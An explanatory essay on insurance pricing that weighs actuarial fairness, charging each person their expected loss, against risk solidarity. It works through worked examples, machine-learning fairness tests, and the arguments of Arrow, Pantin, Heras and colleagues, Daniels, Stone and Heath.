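# What risk models should be aligned to when accuracy undermines solidarity in insurance

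## How insurers turn predictions into prices

Insurance is an arrangement in which many people each pay a fixed sum, the premium, into a common fund, and the few who suffer a loss draw on it. It rests on a statistical regularity. Suppose that each of 10,000 people has a 3 percent chance of losing 100,000 in the coming year, and that one person's loss has no bearing on another's. Any one of them will lose either nothing or a fortune. Together they will suffer about 300 losses, and in roughly two years out of three the cost per head will fall within 170 of 3,000. With a million members that margin shrinks to about 17. Pooling leaves the total damage as it was and takes away most of the uncertainty about what each member will have to pay. (It works much less well for floods and earthquakes, which strike many members at once.)

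The figure of 3,000 is each member's expected loss, the average amount the insurer predicts a person will claim in a period, given what it knows. An insurer that learns which members are likelier to lose can charge them more, and the more it learns, the less its customers share one another's losses. Insurers, regulators and customers have argued for over a century about how far this should go. In *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification* (1985), the legal scholar Kenneth Abraham described attitudes to insurance as divided between assessing each buyer's risk and spreading losses across a group. Predictive models have added a newer question, which is what aim a model should be aligned to when accurate prediction erodes a pool that people have reason to keep.

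### From expected loss to premium

A premium has two parts. The pure premium covers the expected loss, and the loading on top of it pays for administration, profit and a margin against bad years. The ratemaking principles of the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body, covered both parts. As the trade magazine Carrier Management (2021) summarised them, a rate estimates expected future costs and provides for all the costs of transferring the risk. Someone with an expected annual loss of 3,000 might therefore pay 3,600. That customer loses 600 a year on average but accepts this because a certain 3,600 is easier to bear than a small chance of losing 100,000. Disputes about fairness mostly concern the pure premium.

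To set a pure premium, an insurer has to estimate an expected loss that it cannot observe. The American Academy of Actuaries' 1980 booklet *Risk Classification Statement of Principles* describes three ways to do this. An underwriter can use judgment, which is sometimes the only option, as when a new occupation has no claims history. The insurer can track one customer's losses over many years, but this doesn't work for life insurance, where the only claim comes when the customer dies. Or it can observe a group of people with similar characteristics and charge each of them the group's average loss. The last method is the usual one, and it depends on risk classification, which means sorting customers by predicted loss to charge them different prices.

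An insurer can classify people by risk without knowing which of them will claim. The American Academy of Actuaries' booklet called such knowledge both impossible and unnecessary, since there would be nothing to insure if insurers had it. But the insurer must choose how many classes to have. Members of a class should resemble one another, which favours small classes, but an average means little unless it comes from many people. If a class has 100 people who each have a 3 percent chance of a claim, one claim or five in a year would be unremarkable, so the insurer could easily mistake their risk for 5 percent. That mistake would be very unlikely in a class of 100,000. In a later monograph, the Academy concluded that no set of risks has one statistically correct classification, and that the right balance between similarity and class size depends partly on the scheme's purpose.

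### Two kinds of solidarity

Suppose two customers each stand to lose 100,000. One has a 5 percent chance of the loss and the other 3 percent, so their expected losses are 5,000 and 3,000. An insurer can put each in a class with others of the same risk and charge them 5,000 and 3,000, or it can charge both 4,000.

The usual terms for these two arrangements come from the sociologists Turo-Kimmo Lehtonen and Jyri Liukko. Separate prices involve only chance solidarity, in which people with the same expected loss share the losses that happen by chance. The common price of 4,000 adds risk solidarity, in which people known to have different expected losses share losses. The low-risk customer pays a cross-subsidy of 1,000 above their expected loss so that the other customer can pay less than theirs. Lehtonen and Liukko also described income solidarity, in which people with low incomes pay less.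 *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adopts these terms and notes that private insurance usually practises only chance solidarity. This practice follows the rule of actuarial fairness, which is that each person's premium, before expenses, should equal their expected loss.

It is easy to overestimate how much luck a good classification removes. Barry and Charpentier (2022), in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, set out a standard decomposition. Write Y for a person's loss and Θ for a variable that captures their risk perfectly. Then

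Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ]).

The first term on the right is the variation in losses among people of identical risk, which the insurer bears. The second is the variation between risk levels, which policyholders bear through different premiums when prices are classified. A classification can redistribute a great deal of money even if it predicts individual losses very poorly. For a pool made up half of 3 percent risks and half of 5 percent risks, the total variance is 384 million, of which 383 million lies within the classes and 1 million between them. Class therefore explains about a quarter of one percent of the variation in losses, yet pricing by class changes every premium in the pool by 1,000.

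The border between the two solidarities also depends on what the insurer knows. If the insurer cannot tell the two customers apart, both have an expected loss of 4,000 as far as it knows, and a common price is pure chance solidarity. Once a new variable separates them, the same price becomes a subsidy, even though neither customer's risk has changed. *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2023) therefore treats the distinction as rough, though it remains the most useful vocabulary for the dispute.

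### Why classes become finer

Barry and Charpentier point out that a single rate would do without competition. An insurer with no rivals can charge everyone 4,000 and cover its claims. But if a competitor finds a way to recognise customers with a 3 percent risk and offers them cover at 3,500, they will move. The first insurer is left collecting 4,000 from each customer with a 5 percent risk and paying out 5,000 on average, so it must either raise its price or adopt the same classification. The competitor earns 500 per customer on average until another insurer offers 3,200. Competition pushes prices towards 3,000 and 5,000, whatever the firms think about fairness.

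The Academy's booklet described the same pressure from the industry's side. Competition is fiercest for low-cost customers, so an insurer gains by classifying more finely than its rivals. The booklet added that extra refinement should not cost more than it saves the customers in the cheaper class. In the example, a low-risk customer gains 1,000 from being recognised, so a data file at 5 a head is worth buying but a medical examination at 1,500 a head is not. Because this limit depends partly on the cost of information, cheaper data and computing allow insurers to classify more finely.

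Buyers also put pressure on insurers through adverse selection, the tendency of people with higher risk to buy more insurance when the price does not reflect their risk. The Academy's example was the American assessment societies of the early 1900s. Some sold life cover to young and old at one price and lost their younger members, which raised the price for those who stayed and drove more of them out. Donahue and Barocas note in *Better Together?* (2021) that adverse selection has threatened insurance markets less in practice than theory suggests.

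Governments can override both pressures. Community rating laws require insurers to charge everyone in an area the same premium whatever their health, sometimes with limited variation by age or similar traits. American law lets health insurers charge older adults up to three times what they charge younger ones. Such rules often come with risk equalisation, a system of payments between insurers that compensates those whose customers have higher predicted costs.

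### From mutual pools to individual scores

The idea that each person has their own risk, which a good insurer should find, is fairly recent. Ewald (2020), in *The Birth of Solidarity*, a history of the French welfare state first published in French in 1986, starts from the industrial accidents of the nineteenth century. Liberal law treated an accident as somebody's fault, and a court had to decide whose. As factories spread, accidents multiplied, and their totals proved too regular to be explained by individual carelessness. Workers and employers, fighting over who should pay, turned the older practice of commercial insurance into an instrument of the state. Equal contributions seemed fair because everyone was equally ignorant of who would be hurt. Ewald later wrote, in a passage that Fröhlich and Williamson quote, that strictly speaking "there is no such thing as an individual risk", since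 risk can be calculated only across a population.

Private insurers sorted people into groups and charged each person a price based on the group's average. According to Barry and Charpentier, the Kansas insurance regulator declared in 1909 that a rate was not unfairly discriminatory if it treated similar people the same way. The economist Kenneth Arrow formulated the modern version of actuarial fairness in 1963. Both ideas were about groups. An actuary chose a few variables, ignored the rest, and treated every member of a group as average.

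That changed slowly, for more than one reason. Barry, in *Insurance, Big Data and Changing Conceptions of Fairness* (2020), read the twentieth-century proceedings of the Casualty Actuarial Society and found a new ideal gradually emerging, the scientific adjustment of each premium to an "individual risk". Fröhlich and Williamson, drawing on Barry's work, date the break with group thinking to about the 1970s. By then there was also pressure from outside the profession. American feminists objected to sex-based prices because these judged a woman by the average of women, and in 1983 the US Supreme Court agreed, in a case about retirement benefits, that even a true generalisation about a class could not justify treating an individual by it. The critics had asked for people to be treated as individuals, and insurers could respond by collecting more data on each one. Car insurers, for example, began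 to offer policies priced by telematics, small devices that record how fast and how smoothly a customer drives.

It is unclear how much machine learning has changed the way insurers set prices. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, a 2023 draft revision of the standard that American actuaries follow, states that machine learning and related techniques have had a significant impact on risk classification. A task force was still working on the revision in 2025, according to the board's *ASB 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Barry and Charpentier (2022) cited studies in which insurers' pricing models had not changed much and new products had rarely got past the pilot stage. A sociological article on European insurers, *The Old Regime (of Mutualisation) and the Revolution (of Big Data)*, argues that attempts to individualise risk long predate big data and that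 those using big data remain inconclusive. These accounts are compatible if the methods have changed faster than the products. An insurer can replace a table of classes with a learned model and still sell the same annual policy, only with prices that vary more from one customer to the next.

### What a fitted model estimates

A pricing model takes what the insurer knows about a customer, written X (age, postcode, past claims and so on), and returns a number. The insurer trains the model on data about past customers and what each later claimed, using an algorithm that adjusts the model to minimize a measure of error. A common measure is squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual losses.

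Consider all the customers who share the same inputs, and let c be the single number that the model gives them. Their average squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)².

The model cannot reduce the first part, which is luck. The second part is zero when c equals the group's average loss. So a model that minimises squared error predicts, for each person, the mean loss of people with the same inputs, E[Y | X], which is the expected loss defined above. Fröhlich and Williamson point out that training a model in the ordinary way is nearly the same as pursuing actuarial fairness.

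Choosing an error measure already involves deciding what the model is for. If 3 customers in every 100 lose 100,000 and the rest lose nothing, minimizing squared error leads to a prediction of 3,000 per customer, the average loss. Minimizing absolute error, which uses the size of each gap between prediction and loss without squaring it, leads to a prediction of zero, because most of these customers claim nothing. An insurer that charged zero could not cover its claims.

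Good models also tend to be calibrated, meaning that people given the same prediction have average losses equal to that prediction. This is a weaker guarantee of fair treatment than it seems. In the pool of 3 and 5 percent risks, a model that predicts 4,000 for everyone is calibrated, since losses do average 4,000, but so is one that predicts 3,000 for the first group and 5,000 for the second. Fröhlich and Williamson describe a spectrum of calibrated predictors, from one price for the entire population to what insurers call segments of one. The reward for lower error drives models towards finer segments, even when the improvement is tiny. In this pool, separating the two groups cuts the average squared error only from 384 million to 383 million.

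Even the most finely differentiated prediction doesn't give a person's real risk. E[Y | X] is still an average over people who look alike in the data, so two insurers with different data can calculate different expected losses for the same customer and both be right about their averages. As Abraham wrote in his 1985 article, "No one has a true expected loss." This is a problem for anyone who defends individual pricing as giving each person their due. It is less of a problem for insurers, which need accurate averages but don't need to know the truth about any single customer.

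### Prediction, price and pool

An insurance model could be aligned to any of three targets, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them as one.

An insurer predicts what a customer will claim, and the obvious standard for that prediction is accuracy. The price is a separate decision. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* uses one symbol for a person's expected claims and another for the premium that somebody sets on the basis of an estimate. Nothing in the mathematics makes the two equal, so an objection to the price is not necessarily an objection to the model. For example, an insurer can predict claims of 3,000 for one customer and 5,000 for another, believe both figures, and charge each customer 4,000, either because the law requires it or because the insurer prefers it.

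The outcome for the pool, meaning who ends up with cover and who pays for it, depends on the price and on how people respond to it. If the low-risk customer turns down cover at the common price of 4,000, the high-risk customer gets no subsidy. If the high-risk customer cannot afford the accurate price of 5,000, the person most likely to need insurance goes without it. One can judge the outcome by the number of people insured or by loss coverage, the share of a population's expected losses that is insured, and the two measures can disagree. Suppose ten low-risk and ten high-risk people want insurance, with total expected losses of 80,000. A pool that covers all ten low-risk people and five high-risk people insures 15 people and 55,000 of expected losses. A pool that covers five low-risk people and all ten high-risk people also insures 15 people, but 65,000 of expected losses.

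Four positions in the dispute differ over which of these targets matters and how to judge it. Defenders of actuarial fairness want the price to equal the prediction. Advocates of risk solidarity focus on the pool, and accept a gap between price and prediction so that people at high risk can afford to belong to it. A third group focuses on the grounds for treating people differently, and would bar insurers from using traits such as sex or ethnic origin even when they predict well. A fourth wants the most accurate prediction available, using protected traits if they help, and would decide in an explicit later step how much of the predicted difference customers should pay.

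## The case for charging each person their expected cost

The modern rule that a premium should equal the customer's expected loss comes from welfare economics. In his 1963 article on medical care, Arrow imagined an agency that promises to pay all of a person's medical bills. The bills are uncertain, but their average is known, and the agency charges exactly that amount. Arrow called this offer actuarially fair. People who dislike risk gain by buying at that price, and pooling leaves the agency with little risk. Arrow added that they would even accept a somewhat higher price, as long as it was not too far above the average.

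"Fair" here means what it means in "a fair bet", so the definition doesn't imply that anyone deserves to pay m. But later in the article Arrow recommended such prices. He wrote that insurance requires "a maximum possible discrimination of risks" to deliver its full social benefit, with higher premiums for groups that are more often ill. The Blue Cross plans, the large American health plans of the time, tended to charge equal premiums, which Arrow described as redistributing income from people less prone to illness to people more prone to it.

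He then gave a reason not to always see a common price as a subsidy. If a plan guarantees everyone a premium based on the whole membership's costs, it also protects each member against reclassification risk, the risk that their premium will jump because new information puts them in a higher risk class. Life insurers do something similar when they charge a level premium for decades instead of raising it with age. A common price that looks like a subsidy in any single year can therefore be part of a longer-term arrangement that benefits everyone who joins early.

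### Equal treatment and incentives

The moral argument for actuarial fairness long predates Arrow. Heras, Pradier and Teira trace it to an Aristotelian principle of justice in exchange, which scholars formalised in the sixteenth century as equality in risk. Today the argument is usually that customers who bear the same risk should pay the same price. Not every actuary accepts this as the profession's definition. Hanák (2024), a former chair of the Actuarial Association of Europe, challenged it in *Have actuaries been fair in their services?*

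The principle that equal risks should be charged equally doesn't by itself justify risk-based prices, since an insurer that charges everyone 4,000 also satisfies it. Justifying them also requires the other half of Aristotle's formula, that unequal cases call for unequal treatment, and a reason to think that expected loss is the inequality that matters. The legal scholar Spencer Kimball argued that ratemaking should measure the burden each policyholder shifts to the fund and charge exactly for it. Pantin (2025), in *Premium Justice*, defends risk-based pricing but thinks this argument proves too much, because many sellers charge one flat price to customers who cost them different amounts to serve, and no general norm of commerce entitles the cheaper customers to a discount.

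A more practical argument is that risk-based premiums give people a reason to prevent losses. Suppose a homeowner can spend 300 a year on precautions that cut the expected loss from 5,000 to 4,000. With a risk-based premium, the owner saves 1,000 and has good reason to spend the 300. If 10,000 households share one price, the owner's premium falls by only 0.1. Insurance weakens the incentive to avoid losses, an effect usually called moral hazard, and risk-based prices can restore some of that incentive.

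But this argument covers only what customers can change and insurers can observe. It supports a discount for a sprinkler system, but not a higher premium for a family history of cancer. Pantin observes that most of the classifications people fight over are ones where they also dispute how much control customers have. Opinions about control also shift. Fröhlich and Williamson recount that the large effect of smoking on lifespan was known in the 1960s, but life insurers did not widely charge smokers more until the 1980s, and that the delay had to do with how socially acceptable smoking was.

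### Pantin's argument from equal benefit

Pantin wants to defend charging people their expected cost even for risks they didn't choose. He thinks adverse selection, the standard efficiency argument, justifies only rough risk classes. He argues instead from equality, comparing people's consumer surplus rather than their premiums. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its actual price.

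In his example, Charles has a genetic disease and expects medical costs of $5,000 this year, though the actual figure could be much higher or lower. David is healthier and expects $3,500. Each would pay up to 25 percent more than his expected costs to avoid the uncertainty. An insurer with no running costs can break even by charging each of them $4,250, or by charging each his own expected costs.

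| | Charles | David | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $5,000 | $3,500 | $1,500 |
| Most he would pay | $6,250 | $4,375 | $1,875 |
| Surplus at one price of $4,250 | $2,000 | $125 | $1,875 |
| Surplus at risk-based prices | $1,250 | $875 | $375 |

Under either scheme, both men buy insurance and the total surplus is $2,125. Neither man could have produced the surplus alone, since insurance needs a pool. Pantin concludes that neither has a better claim to it, that an equal split is the natural baseline, and that risk-based prices come closer to an equal split. He cites experiments with the ultimatum game as support. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. American players tend to settle on an even split.

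The algebra is short. Write W for the most each man would pay, L for his expected loss and P for a common price. With a common price, the gap between their surpluses is

(W_Charles − P) − (W_David − P) = W_Charles − W_David.

With risk-based prices it is

(W_Charles − L_Charles) − (W_David − L_David) = (W_Charles − W_David) − (L_Charles − L_David).

So Charles's lead shrinks by the difference in expected losses, here $1,500, but doesn't vanish. An equal split would give each man $1,062.50 and would require Charles to pay $5,187.50, which is more than his expected loss. Strictly equal benefit is therefore a different goal from actuarial fairness, and Pantin claims only that risk-based pricing gets closer to equal benefit than a common price does.

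Pantin argues that cinemas don't equalise surplus among their customers because they would have to charge keen customers more, and competitors would undercut them. In insurance, the customers who value cover most also tend to cost most, so competition itself pushes their prices up, and the fair prices happen to be efficient too.

### Where the surplus argument can fail

Pantin assumes that willingness to pay rises with expected loss. Often it does, but income limits what people can pay. Suppose Charles is poor and can pay at most $4,300. At the common price, he gets a surplus of $50 and David gets $125. At risk-based prices, Charles goes without insurance and gets nothing, while David gets $875. The gap between them is now much larger under risk-based pricing.

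Predictable illness causes a different difficulty. Arrow remarked that insurance in the strict sense is probably pointless for people who already have a chronic illness. Suppose Charles's condition costs exactly $5,000 every year. He has no uncertainty to escape, so he would pay at most $5,000 for insurance. This is still above David's limit of $4,375, as Pantin's assumption requires. The common price gives Charles a surplus of $750 and David $125, while risk-based prices give Charles nothing and David $875. The gap grows from $625 in Charles's favor to $875 in David's. Pantin's inequality shows that the high-risk customer's lead shrinks, but the final division can still be less equal. To rule that out, he would also have to assume that people at higher risk don't value the removal of uncertainty much less than others do. Pantin says that private insurance has to pool prospective losses and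 that paying for misfortunes that have already happened is a job for government, but this leaves many of the hardest cases in health insurance outside his argument.

He also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to both men. If a dollar does Charles twice as much good, the common price gives him a benefit worth 4,000 of David's dollars and gives David 125, while risk-based prices give them 2,500 and 875. Risk-based pricing still narrows the gap, but the total falls from 4,125 to 3,375. Pricing now affects the total benefit as well as how it is divided, so anyone who cares about total well-being has a reason to prefer the common price.

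The argument depends mostly on the assumption that only the surplus from insurance counts. If Charles and David each earn $30,000, each has $25,750 left after paying the common premium. After risk-based premiums, Charles has $25,000 and David $26,500. To a luck egalitarian, who objects to inequalities that people did not choose, risk-based pricing has created an inequality of $1,500. Pantin defends counting only the surplus as practical, because it lets one judge a premium without judging the whole distribution of wealth. Like the philosopher Joseph Heath, whom he quotes, he would leave wider redistribution to institutions other than the market.

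Pantin makes two large concessions. The first is that if people could insure their health before birth, they would all face identical risks and a common price would give everyone the same surplus. This extends Arrow's point about the longer bargain to the earliest possible starting point. The second is that the case against risk-based prices is strong where regulating insurance is the only politically feasible way to secure basic care. He also says that applying his own argument rigorously, by charging people more because of their race or genes, would be hard to accept. His argument still supports a presumption in favour of risk-based pricing, which is strongest where the insurance is not essential and the buyers differ in little except risk.

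### Three tests from machine learning

Researchers who study bias in predictive models have proposed several ways to check whether a model treats groups fairly. Three matter here. Let P be the premium, Y the amount a customer later claims, and A the customer's group, such as men or women. Stated in terms of averages, the tests are:

- Independence: the groups pay the same premium on average, so E[P | A = 0] = E[P | A = 1].
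- Separation: among people who turn out to have the same claims, the groups paid the same premium on average, so E[P | Y = y, A = 0] = E[P | Y = y, A = 1].
- Sufficiency: among people who pay the same premium, the groups have the same claims on average, so E[Y | P = p, A = 0] = E[Y | P = p, A = 1].

Sufficiency is a close relative of calibration. Calibration within groups also requires the average claims to equal p.

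*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* argues that sufficiency is the right test for private insurance that pools only luck. A small example shows why the other two tests fit badly. Group A has two customers with a 3 percent chance of losing 100,000 and one with a 5 percent chance. Group B has one customer at 3 percent and two at 5 percent. If each customer pays their expected loss of 3,000 or 5,000, group A pays 3,667 on average and group B pays 4,333, which violates independence. To equalize the averages while still charging equal risks equally, the insurer needs a low-risk price l and a high-risk price h such that 2l + h = l + 2h, which is true only if l = h. It must then charge everyone the same price, which a private insurer facing competitors may be unable to sustain.

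Separation compares people by what happened to them, while the purpose of insurance is to stop luck from deciding who bears a loss. Few people think that drivers who had no accident this year should have paid nothing. Accurate prices also fail separation whenever groups differ in their mix of risks. In the example, customers who make no claim pay about 3,657 on average in group A and about 4,324 in group B, because group B contains more high-risk people.

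The case for sufficiency rests on an analogy with a shop. A premium buys cover for an expected amount of loss. If women and men both pay $800 but the men's expected claims are twice as high, the insurer is like a baker who sells men twice as much bread for the same money. Insurers can check for this by comparing the average claims of men and women who paid similar premiums.

One such check used data on 678,013 French motor liability policies. The researchers fitted a standard pricing model to 80 percent of the policies, using the driver's age, the car's power and fuel, the local population density and the region, and tested it on the rest. The model left out the car's age, and it systematically overcharged owners of cars less than ten years old relative to their claims. When the researchers added the car's age, the systematic difference disappeared and the predictions became slightly more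 accurate. They cautioned that adding a variable will not always help.

A common price can be unfair by this standard. If everyone in the example paid 4,000, members of group B would get more cover for their money than members of group A. Someone who believes that low risks should subsidise high risks will see that as the purpose of the scheme. The argument for sufficiency is based on the assumption that private insurers owe people only chance solidarity, so an insurer can use it to check prices, but it cannot settle whether prices should follow risk. Sufficiency also doesn't determine how high prices should be, so an insurer could double every premium and still meet the standard.

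### Which average is a person's own?

All these arguments refer to a customer's expected loss as if there were one figure to find, but the figure depends on the insurer's data. Suppose that drivers fall into four groups of equal size, with these average annual losses:

| | High mileage | Low mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 700 | 300 |
| Older | 500 | 100 |

An insurer that records only age will charge young drivers 500 and older drivers 300. A rival that records only mileage will charge high-mileage drivers 600 and low-mileage drivers 200. Both models are calibrated, but a young driver with low mileage would pay 500 to the first insurer and 200 to the second. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, because a probability describes a class of cases and every person belongs to many classes.

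The rule that an insurer should use everything it knows gives 300 here, which is a better estimate than 500 or 200. But another variable, such as night driving, might split the 300 group into people who average 450 and people who average 150. Fröhlich and Williamson point out that the finest calibrated prediction would be the outcome itself. There would then be nothing left to insure, so accuracy alone cannot settle where refinement should stop. In practice, insurers stop when further data would no longer pay for itself, which has little to do with what anyone deserves. The legal scholar Tom Baker took this as evidence that risk classification was based on utility and no deeper moral principle. Pantin correctly answers that insurers' motives don't determine whether their prices are fair, but this doesn't establish which price is fair.

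With a neural network, it is also harder to tell whose losses went into the average. Fröhlich and Williamson call these people a hidden collective, because customers cannot see whom the model has grouped them with. They report that Frezal and Barry, two critics of actuarial fairness, object that the expected value makes sense for the insurer but not for the customer. If each customer has a 3 percent chance of losing 100,000, the insurer pays out about 3,000 per policy on average, but no customer loses that amount.

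A defender can give up the idea of a true individual risk and still show that a model is unfair to a named group. The age-only model, for example, fails sufficiency when drivers are compared by mileage, because among those who pay 500, high-mileage drivers claim 700 and the others 300. A stricter criterion, multicalibration, requires predictions to be right on average for each of many overlapping groups. The groups must be big enough to give reliable averages, and someone has to choose them on grounds other than accuracy. In *A three-pillar governance framework for fair insurance pricing* (Institut Louis Bachelier, 2025), Arthur Charpentier, Olivier Côté and Marie-Pier Côté leave room for such grounds by making actuarial fairness one of three principles, alongside solidarity and causation.

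### Fair prices without a benchmark

Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024), in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*, respond by dropping expected value as the benchmark for a fair price. They describe a policy that pays nothing with probability 0.81, 50 euros with probability 0.18 and 100 euros with probability 0.01. Its expected value is 10 euros, which is the fair price before expenses on the standard view. They ask why this weighted average should set the price rather than some other. They consider any price fair if the parties agree on it while equally uncertain about the insured event and neither hides what they know.

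They take the idea from the seventeenth-century French jurist Jean Domat. In his example, a group of childless friends pay into a fund for the dowries of any daughters they may have. Some will have only sons and get nothing back. The arrangement is still fair, because when they join, none of them knows who will have daughters.

The philosopher Xavier Landes objected that customers can't estimate their own risks well enough for their consent to mean much. Heras and colleagues reply that the experts' figures are also partly conventions. For example, different mortality tables give life expectancies for Japanese women in 2070 that differ by 11 years. The three argue that ordinary customers can compare prices and judge which suits them because regulators limit how far insurers may differ from one another and which risk factors they may use. They add that expected value is a sound guide for a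 company with thousands of policies, but that people who buy insurance a few times in their lives are not irrational if they decide some other way.

This solves the reference-class problem, since the fair price no longer depends on finding the right class. But it gives up the claim that people should pay their expected cost. If Charles and David both understood the terms and agreed to pay $4,250, that price would be as fair as any other. The condition of equal uncertainty also becomes harder to meet as prediction improves, because an insurer with a good model may know more about a driver's chances than the driver does. Heras and colleagues rely on regulators to correct that imbalance, which leaves regulators to decide much of what counts as fair.

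Heras and colleagues test their view on the case of Ed Stein, an American who at 65 chose a subsidised private Medicare plan over the traditional public one. Seven years later he had cancer, and his plan had no good local specialist. To return to the public programme he needed supplementary cover, which insurers must offer on equal terms only in the six months after a person turns 65. None would now sell it to him at a price he could afford. Stein said of choosing health cover that "it is almost impossible to figure it out." Heras and colleagues conclude that his exclusion was fair unless someone had misled him when he joined, because he and the insurer had been equally ignorant of his future health.

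## The case for sharing the cost of known differences in risk

The most familiar argument for risk solidarity starts from needs like Ed Stein's need for care. Anyone who thinks Heras and colleagues should have given weight to his need already leans towards risk solidarity. Even a purely selfish person would agree to some risk solidarity before learning their own risk, and governments have practical reasons to redistribute through premiums instead of taxes.

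### Health care as a matter of need

The philosopher Norman Daniels developed the argument from need during the AIDS epidemic, when nearly all American health insurers refused people who had the disease and many screened for the virus. In 1987, Karen Clifford and Russell Iuculano, two representatives of the life insurance industry, had defended the screening on the grounds that an insurer has a responsibility to match each premium to the policyholder's risk. This implies that an insurer wrongs its healthier customers if it fails to screen. In *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic*, Daniels (1990) pointed out that if fairness requires screening, insurers don't have to show that a country relying on private cover can get care to the sick, as they would if screening were merely permissible.

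Daniels granted that a premium can be accurate, but argued that its accuracy makes it fair only if people have a right to profit from any of their traits, including a low chance of falling ill. Americans reject such a right for race and sex in hiring, and most countries reject it for health. Insurers don't follow it either. If low-risk people had this right, insurers would have to look for every difference between customers, or at least use every test on the market, but they use only the profitable ones. The right would then cover only the differences that the market happens to reward, which didn't seem to Daniels like a basic principle of justice. His objection doesn't apply to Pantin's argument from equal surplus, which doesn't depend on people owning their risk profiles.

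Daniels bases his own case on the way health care protects opportunity. Disease and disability narrow the range of lives open to someone with given talents, and treatment keeps people close to normal functioning or compensates them for losing it. If a society owes its members fair equality of opportunity, as the philosopher John Rawls held, it has to remove financial barriers to care as far as it can afford to, including higher prices for people who are likely to need treatment. Daniels thought the purpose of health insurance was to guarantee access to treatment. Insurers reply that nobody can buy fire cover once the fire engines are on the way, but he thought this was persuasive only if health insurance exists to manage financial risk. He admitted that the premise about opportunity is open to dispute, and philosophers who treat justice as a bargain between people with unequal starting points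 may not arrive at it.

The argument shows that the healthy should help to pay for the sick, but leaves open how. Suppose that ten people in a hundred expect medical costs of 12,000 a year and the other ninety expect 2,000. A common premium would be 3,000. If private insurers turn the ten away and charge the rest 2,000, a public plan can take the ten at the same 2,000 and cover the missing 100,000 with a tax of 1,000 on all hundred people. Everyone again pays 3,000. Daniels concluded that in a just system with both public and private insurers, actuarial fairness would survive mainly as bookkeeping, a way of deciding which costs appear as premiums and which as taxes. (An income tax would move more of the cost to the rich.)

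The political scientist Deborah Stone, writing about the same dispute in The American Prospect, argued that every insurance policy moves money from members without a loss to members with one. Clifford and Iuculano complained of a "forced subsidy" only when an insurer could predict the transfer, and Stone saw no reason to call that transfer more coercive than the others. Stone thought the real disagreement was whether insurance should pay out according to people's contributions or their needs. Insurers at the time rejected about 8 percent of applicants for individual health cover as "uninsurable". Stone pointed out that this word, though it sounds like a diagnosis, reflects a group's decision about whom to admit. Jost (2012), in *A Mutual Aid Society?*, recalls that Stone's classic 1993 article set mutual aid, "the essence of community", against the principle that each person should pay for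 their own risk.

Both writers considered people who bring illness on themselves. Daniels observed that hardly anyone wants to charge more for risky sports, and that class, education and culture strongly predict risky behaviour. Stone added that nearly every known risk factor is more common among the poor, so charging more for unhealthy habits would penalise people who already have less money and worse health. Neither wanted unlimited sharing. Someone who learns that they are dying and then buys an enormous life policy is exploiting the pool. Once everyone had basic cover, Stone would have let life insurers test applicants for very large policies, perhaps those above three times the median income.

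Stone went too far in predicting that enough accurate tests would leave everyone paying only for themselves. As the pool of 3 and 5 percent risks showed, people sorted into accurate classes can still share nearly all of their bad luck. But whether the transfer was foreseeable matters to the person paying, because agreeing to pay a stranger's known bills is a gift, whereas agreeing to share bad luck can be in anyone's interest.

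That is the core of Joseph Heath's objection. In a passage that Pantin quotes, Heath allows that there may be a moral case for such generosity, but says that to regulate a market on that basis is "essentially to argue that there should not be a marketplace". Daniels partly agreed. He held that society has the duty to provide access and that insurers who screen are responding to their incentives, though he blamed those who had lobbied against public insurance.

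But a legislature can make duties to high-risk people part of the terms on which insurers do business. Daniels's example was the Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans that accepted everyone who applied, charged a common rate, and in return received special tax status and hospital discounts. Avraham (2021) argues more generally that guaranteed demand and protection from competition can justify imposing such duties on private insurers. Heath's position is also milder than the quotation suggests. *Reasonable Restrictions on Underwriting* (Heath 2007) defends only a limited right to select and price customers by risk, with exceptions where other important social goals are at stake. His objection applies most strongly to a law that requires insurers to charge a common price but does nothing to keep low-risk customers from leaving.

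### Insurance against being a bad risk

The argument from need applies only to things that a society owes its members. A second argument applies to any insurable loss and assumes only that people dislike uncertainty. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that new information can leave everyone worse off, judged before anyone knows what it will show, because nobody can insure against an outcome that is already public.

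Suppose a loss of 10,000 has either a 10 percent or a 30 percent chance of happening to each person, and the two are equally likely. Before anyone takes a test, every person's expected loss is 2,000 and an insurer without running costs can charge everyone that. After a public test, half the people pay 1,000 and half pay 3,000. The average premium is still 2,000. But someone who has yet to take the test now faces a gamble over the premium. Write w for income and u for the benefit a person gets from the money left after paying. If each extra unit of money does a little less good than the one before, then

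u(w − 2,000) > ½u(w − 1,000) + ½u(w − 3,000).

How much this matters depends on the shape of the utility curve. A common choice is the logarithm, under which an even chance of two sums is worth their geometric mean. With an income of 12,000, a person has 10,000 left after paying the common price. If the test affects prices, they have an even chance of being left with 11,000 or 9,000, which is worth √(11,000 × 9,000), or about 9,950. Each person would therefore pay about 50 to stop the test from affecting prices. If the two premiums were 500 and 3,500, they would pay about 113. The cost of reclassification risk grows roughly with the square of the gap between premiums, so it is minor when prices differ slightly but serious when an illness multiplies someone's premium.

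This is the protection that Arrow saw in a common price. Here the low-risk person gives up 1,000 and the high-risk person gains 1,000. Everyone would sign up before getting their results, but half would want to leave afterwards.

The loss comes from letting a medical test's result change the premium, not from the test itself. If a bad result lets someone prevent the illness cheaply, the test may be worth far more than 50. Daniels feared that insurers who demanded HIV results would also discourage people from finding out whether they were infected, and so undermine efforts to prevent the disease.

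Private contracts can provide some of the missing protection. If an insurer sells a two-year policy for 2,000 a year and the test comes at the end of the first year, its low-risk customers will leave in the second, when a rival offers them cover for 1,000. The insurer can keep them by charging 3,000 in the first year and 1,000 in the second, using the early overpayment to cover high-risk customers' later costs. But customers must then pay more at the start, and they lose the overpayment if they change insurers. This arrangement also can't help people whose high risk is known from birth, because they can't buy cover before it is known.

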